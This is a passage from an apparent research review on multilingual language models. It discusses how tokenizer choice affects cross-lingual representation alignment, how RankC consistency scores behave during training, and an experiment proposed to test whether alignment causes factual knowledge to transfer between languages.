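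The model also translated into Japanese and Chinese more accurately than out of them. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.2-3B rendered Chinese and Japanese answers poorly. But the translation prompts named the output language and included five examples in it, unlike an ordinary factual question.

Individual answers were unstable throughout training. The model translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at some checkpoint, but got about 44% of those wrong at the end. With 200 checkpoints, some of the early successes must have been luck. Even so, the figures make it risky to infer from a working shared space that the model will answer a particular question reliably. The training run was also short. EuroLLM, trained on about a hundred times as much text, scored 61.1% on the same test.

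### Changing only the tokenizer

The studies of EuroLLM and the nine-language model track shared representations but don't vary how strongly they develop. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) varied this by changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The tokenizer's vocabulary is fixed, here at about 64,000 tokens, so if it is built from text in hundreds of languages, each language gets few tokens of its own and ordinary German or Arabic words break into many fragments.

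The researchers built tokenizers from 419, 20, five or two languages and trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters each, on up to 30 billion tokens. They trained 16 of the models on English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese, and the other 23 on a single language for comparison.

To measure alignment at layer $l$, they took $n$ sentences and their translations and computed the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other:

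$$\text{alignment}(l) = \frac{\text{number of sentences } i \text{ with } S_{ii} > S_{ij} \text{ and } S_{ii} > S_{ji} \text{ for every } j \neq i}{n}.$$

The score is the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence, in both directions. Tokenizers built from fewer languages raised this score substantially in layers 0 to 8, while the later layers were already well aligned. The gap appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion training tokens and lasted until the end of training. Chinese was an exception, since its alignment fell when the tokenizer was built from two languages instead of five.

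Answers also became readable earlier in the forward pass. When the researchers applied the logit lens to "The capital of France is:", "Paris" appeared at an earlier layer with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, in all four partner languages. Across translation and factual questions, the model generally settled on its output token 0.2 to 2 layers sooner. Part of this shift may come from the tokens themselves, because predicting a whole word as the first token is a different task from predicting a single letter. But accuracy on a set of factual questions also began to rise at earlier layers.

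The researchers then measured transfer by comparing a bilingual model with a single-language model that had read the same amount of the target language:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting unseen text, measured per byte so that different tokenizers are comparable. A positive value means that learning a second language helped. The table gives averages over the four language pairs, except in the second column.

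| Languages in the tokenizer | First layer where English–German alignment reaches 0.90 | Transfer into the partner language | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Alignment moved three layers earlier, but transfer stayed at or slightly below zero, which the researchers call an alignment-transfer dissociation. With every tokenizer, transfer from English helped French, was about neutral for German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese. They trained each model only once, so random variation between training runs could hide small effects of the tokenizer.

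Their measure of transfer covers all text prediction, of which factual knowledge is a small part, so factual transfer could change while the overall measure stays flat. Text prediction can also improve with little factual transfer. Gaber and colleagues found that training on English and Arabic together made their model slightly better at predicting text than training on either half of the data alone, yet hardly any invented facts transferred between the languages.

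Von Rad and his co-authors did look at facts in a separate test. They took facts that a bilingual model answered correctly in both languages, with differently spelled answers, and found the 100 MLP neurons that mattered most for each fact in each language. Then they switched off one language's neurons and measured how far the probability of the answer fell in the other language:

$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}.$$

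Here $d_{\text{cross}}$ is the damage from switching off the other language's neurons, and $d_{\text{own}}$ is the damage from switching off the language's own neurons. The $b$ terms subtract the damage from switching off neurons that belong to a different fact. With the two-language tokenizers, the fraction was 0.22 higher for French than with the 419-language tokenizer, at 0.56, and more than three times as high for Arabic, at 0.33, but it was nearly the same for Chinese.

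Better tokenization made facts share more of their neurons across languages. For German, though, part of the rise from 0.51 to 0.61 came from a smaller denominator, because switching off German's own neurons did less damage. The test also included only facts the model already got right in both languages, so it can't show whether more sharing leads the model to get more facts right in both.

### Why RankC can level off while accuracy rises

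The same study measured answer consistency during training on PolyFact, the question set von Rad and colleagues built for their consistency training. RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages, reached about 0.75 to 0.80 for English–German and English–French after only 2 billion tokens, then barely changed. For Arabic and Chinese, it rose by only 0.04 to 0.07 over the rest of training. Over the same period, accuracy improved substantially and the representations continued to align.

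In OLMo, by contrast, consistency rose and fell with accuracy. This difference comes mostly from how consistency is measured, because the score used for OLMo counts only correct answers, while RankC also increases when two languages agree on a wrong answer. A hypothetical model that answers 100 four-option questions at two checkpoints illustrates the effect.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
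|---|---|---|
| Same option chosen, and it is right | 25 | 60 |
| Same option chosen, and it is wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Right only in English | 9 | 13 |
| Right only in the other language | 6 | 7 |
| Different options chosen, both wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Share of questions with the same first choice | 75% | 75% |
| Facts right in both ÷ facts right in at least one | 25/40 = 0.63 | 60/80 = 0.75 |

The two languages agree equally often at both checkpoints, so a measure that depends mainly on the first choice stays flat. The overlap of correct answers rises because many of the shared choices have changed from wrong to right.

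Chance agreement also raises RankC scores. With four candidates and the weights that Qi and colleagues defined, two unrelated rankings would score about 0.38 on average. A score between 0.75 and 0.80 would mean that the two languages share a first choice on at least 61% to 69% of the questions. The tokenizer study doesn't give its RankC formula, so these figures assume that it used the standard one on PolyFact's four options.

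Early agreement could arise without any transfer of facts. Early in training, a model probably ranks common names above rare ones in every language, so it would rank London above Vaduz whatever the question. English, German and French also spell many names identically, which would raise RankC for the pairs that reach 0.75 first. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* similarly found that continued training on Persian text partly aligned the model's Persian rankings of candidate answers with its English ones, even for people and places that the Persian text never mentioned, while few facts transferred.

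An early plateau in RankC is therefore weak evidence that a model's factual knowledge became consistent early. It shows that the model's preferences among answers became similar across languages early, but some of those preferences may be guesses.

### Is alignment a cause, a by-product or a precondition?

A model can answer consistently across languages without sharing anything between them. In the models that Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English, almost no facts transferred between the copies, but a model could still learn a fact separately in each. It would then answer consistently on any fact it had read often enough in both. Alignment matters for facts that a model has read mostly or only in one language.

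For those facts, there is experimental evidence that sharing can cause transfer. Forcing the two copies of English to share part of each token's starting vector produced transfer once the shared part passed a threshold. The transfer score was 8.6% when the copies shared a fifth of the vector and 82.7% when they shared half. When matching tokens started with identical vectors that training could change, transfer reached 78.6%. This was lower than the nearly 100% from tying the vectors together permanently, because training pulled some of them apart.

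Such a threshold would also help explain the tokenizer study's result. Better tokenization may have increased alignment without bringing the languages close enough for much to transfer between them. This is speculative, since the threshold comes from experiments with copies of one language and concerns the similarity of token vectors, not of whole sentences.

Much of what researchers measure as alignment is not enough for transfer. The token vectors for the two copies of English had a similar overall structure, and a linear transformation could largely map one set onto the other, but matching tokens did not have matching vectors. The separately trained models that Zhou and colleagues studied needed a fitted rotation before facts could move between them, and nobody fits one inside a multilingual model. Similar structure alone therefore doesn't help a model answer an Arabic question with a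 fact it learned in English.

The evidence best fits the view that alignment is necessary for transferring facts but not enough on its own. The claim that it is not enough is better supported. OLMo's states aligned on facts that it never recalled, and in the tokenizer study, raising alignment did not increase what one language gained from the other. The evidence that alignment is necessary comes mainly from small models and invented facts.

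### A training experiment that would decide

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes aligning representations during pretraining as largely unexplored. Gaber and colleagues have since tried it with a 360-million-parameter English–Arabic model, which they penalized when matching chunks of English and Arabic text had dissimilar hidden states. With the penalty, reading a fact in one language helped the model in the other language 2.5% as much as reading it there directly, compared with 0.9% without the penalty.

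Unless the penalty made the right states more similar, this result doesn't count against the idea that alignment alone makes answers consistent. The penalty acted on averages over whole chunks of text, so a model could satisfy it by matching the general topic while its representations of a particular company's name in the two scripts stayed far apart.

A decisive experiment would train several copies of one bilingual model on the same text with the same tokenizer, and insert invented facts, some of them in English only. The copies would differ only in a term that either pulls together or pushes apart the hidden states for the same invented name in the two languages. At frequent checkpoints, the researchers would measure how similar those states are and how often the model recalls the English-only facts in Arabic. The three views predict different results:

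| View of alignment | Recall when states are pulled together | Recall when states are pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| It is enough to cause transfer | Rises, soon after the states align | Falls |
| It is necessary but not enough | Hardly changes | Falls |
| It only accompanies transfer | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

The starting model must already transfer some facts, or pushing the states apart could not reduce transfer. English paired with word-by-word translated Russian would work, since Gaber and colleagues measured a transfer score of 23.3% for that pair. The experiment also needs two controls. First, facts that the model read in Arabic should stay equally easy to recall, which would show that the extra term hasn't simply damaged the model. Second, another copy of the model should be trained to pull together the states of unrelated names, to test whether any penalty of this kind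 changes recall.

If pulling the names together did raise recall, patching at the same checkpoints could show which stage had improved. The 39 models in the tokenizer study took 4,330 GPU-hours and 2,930 hours on Amazon's Trainium chips in total, so a university group could afford to train a dozen models of that size.
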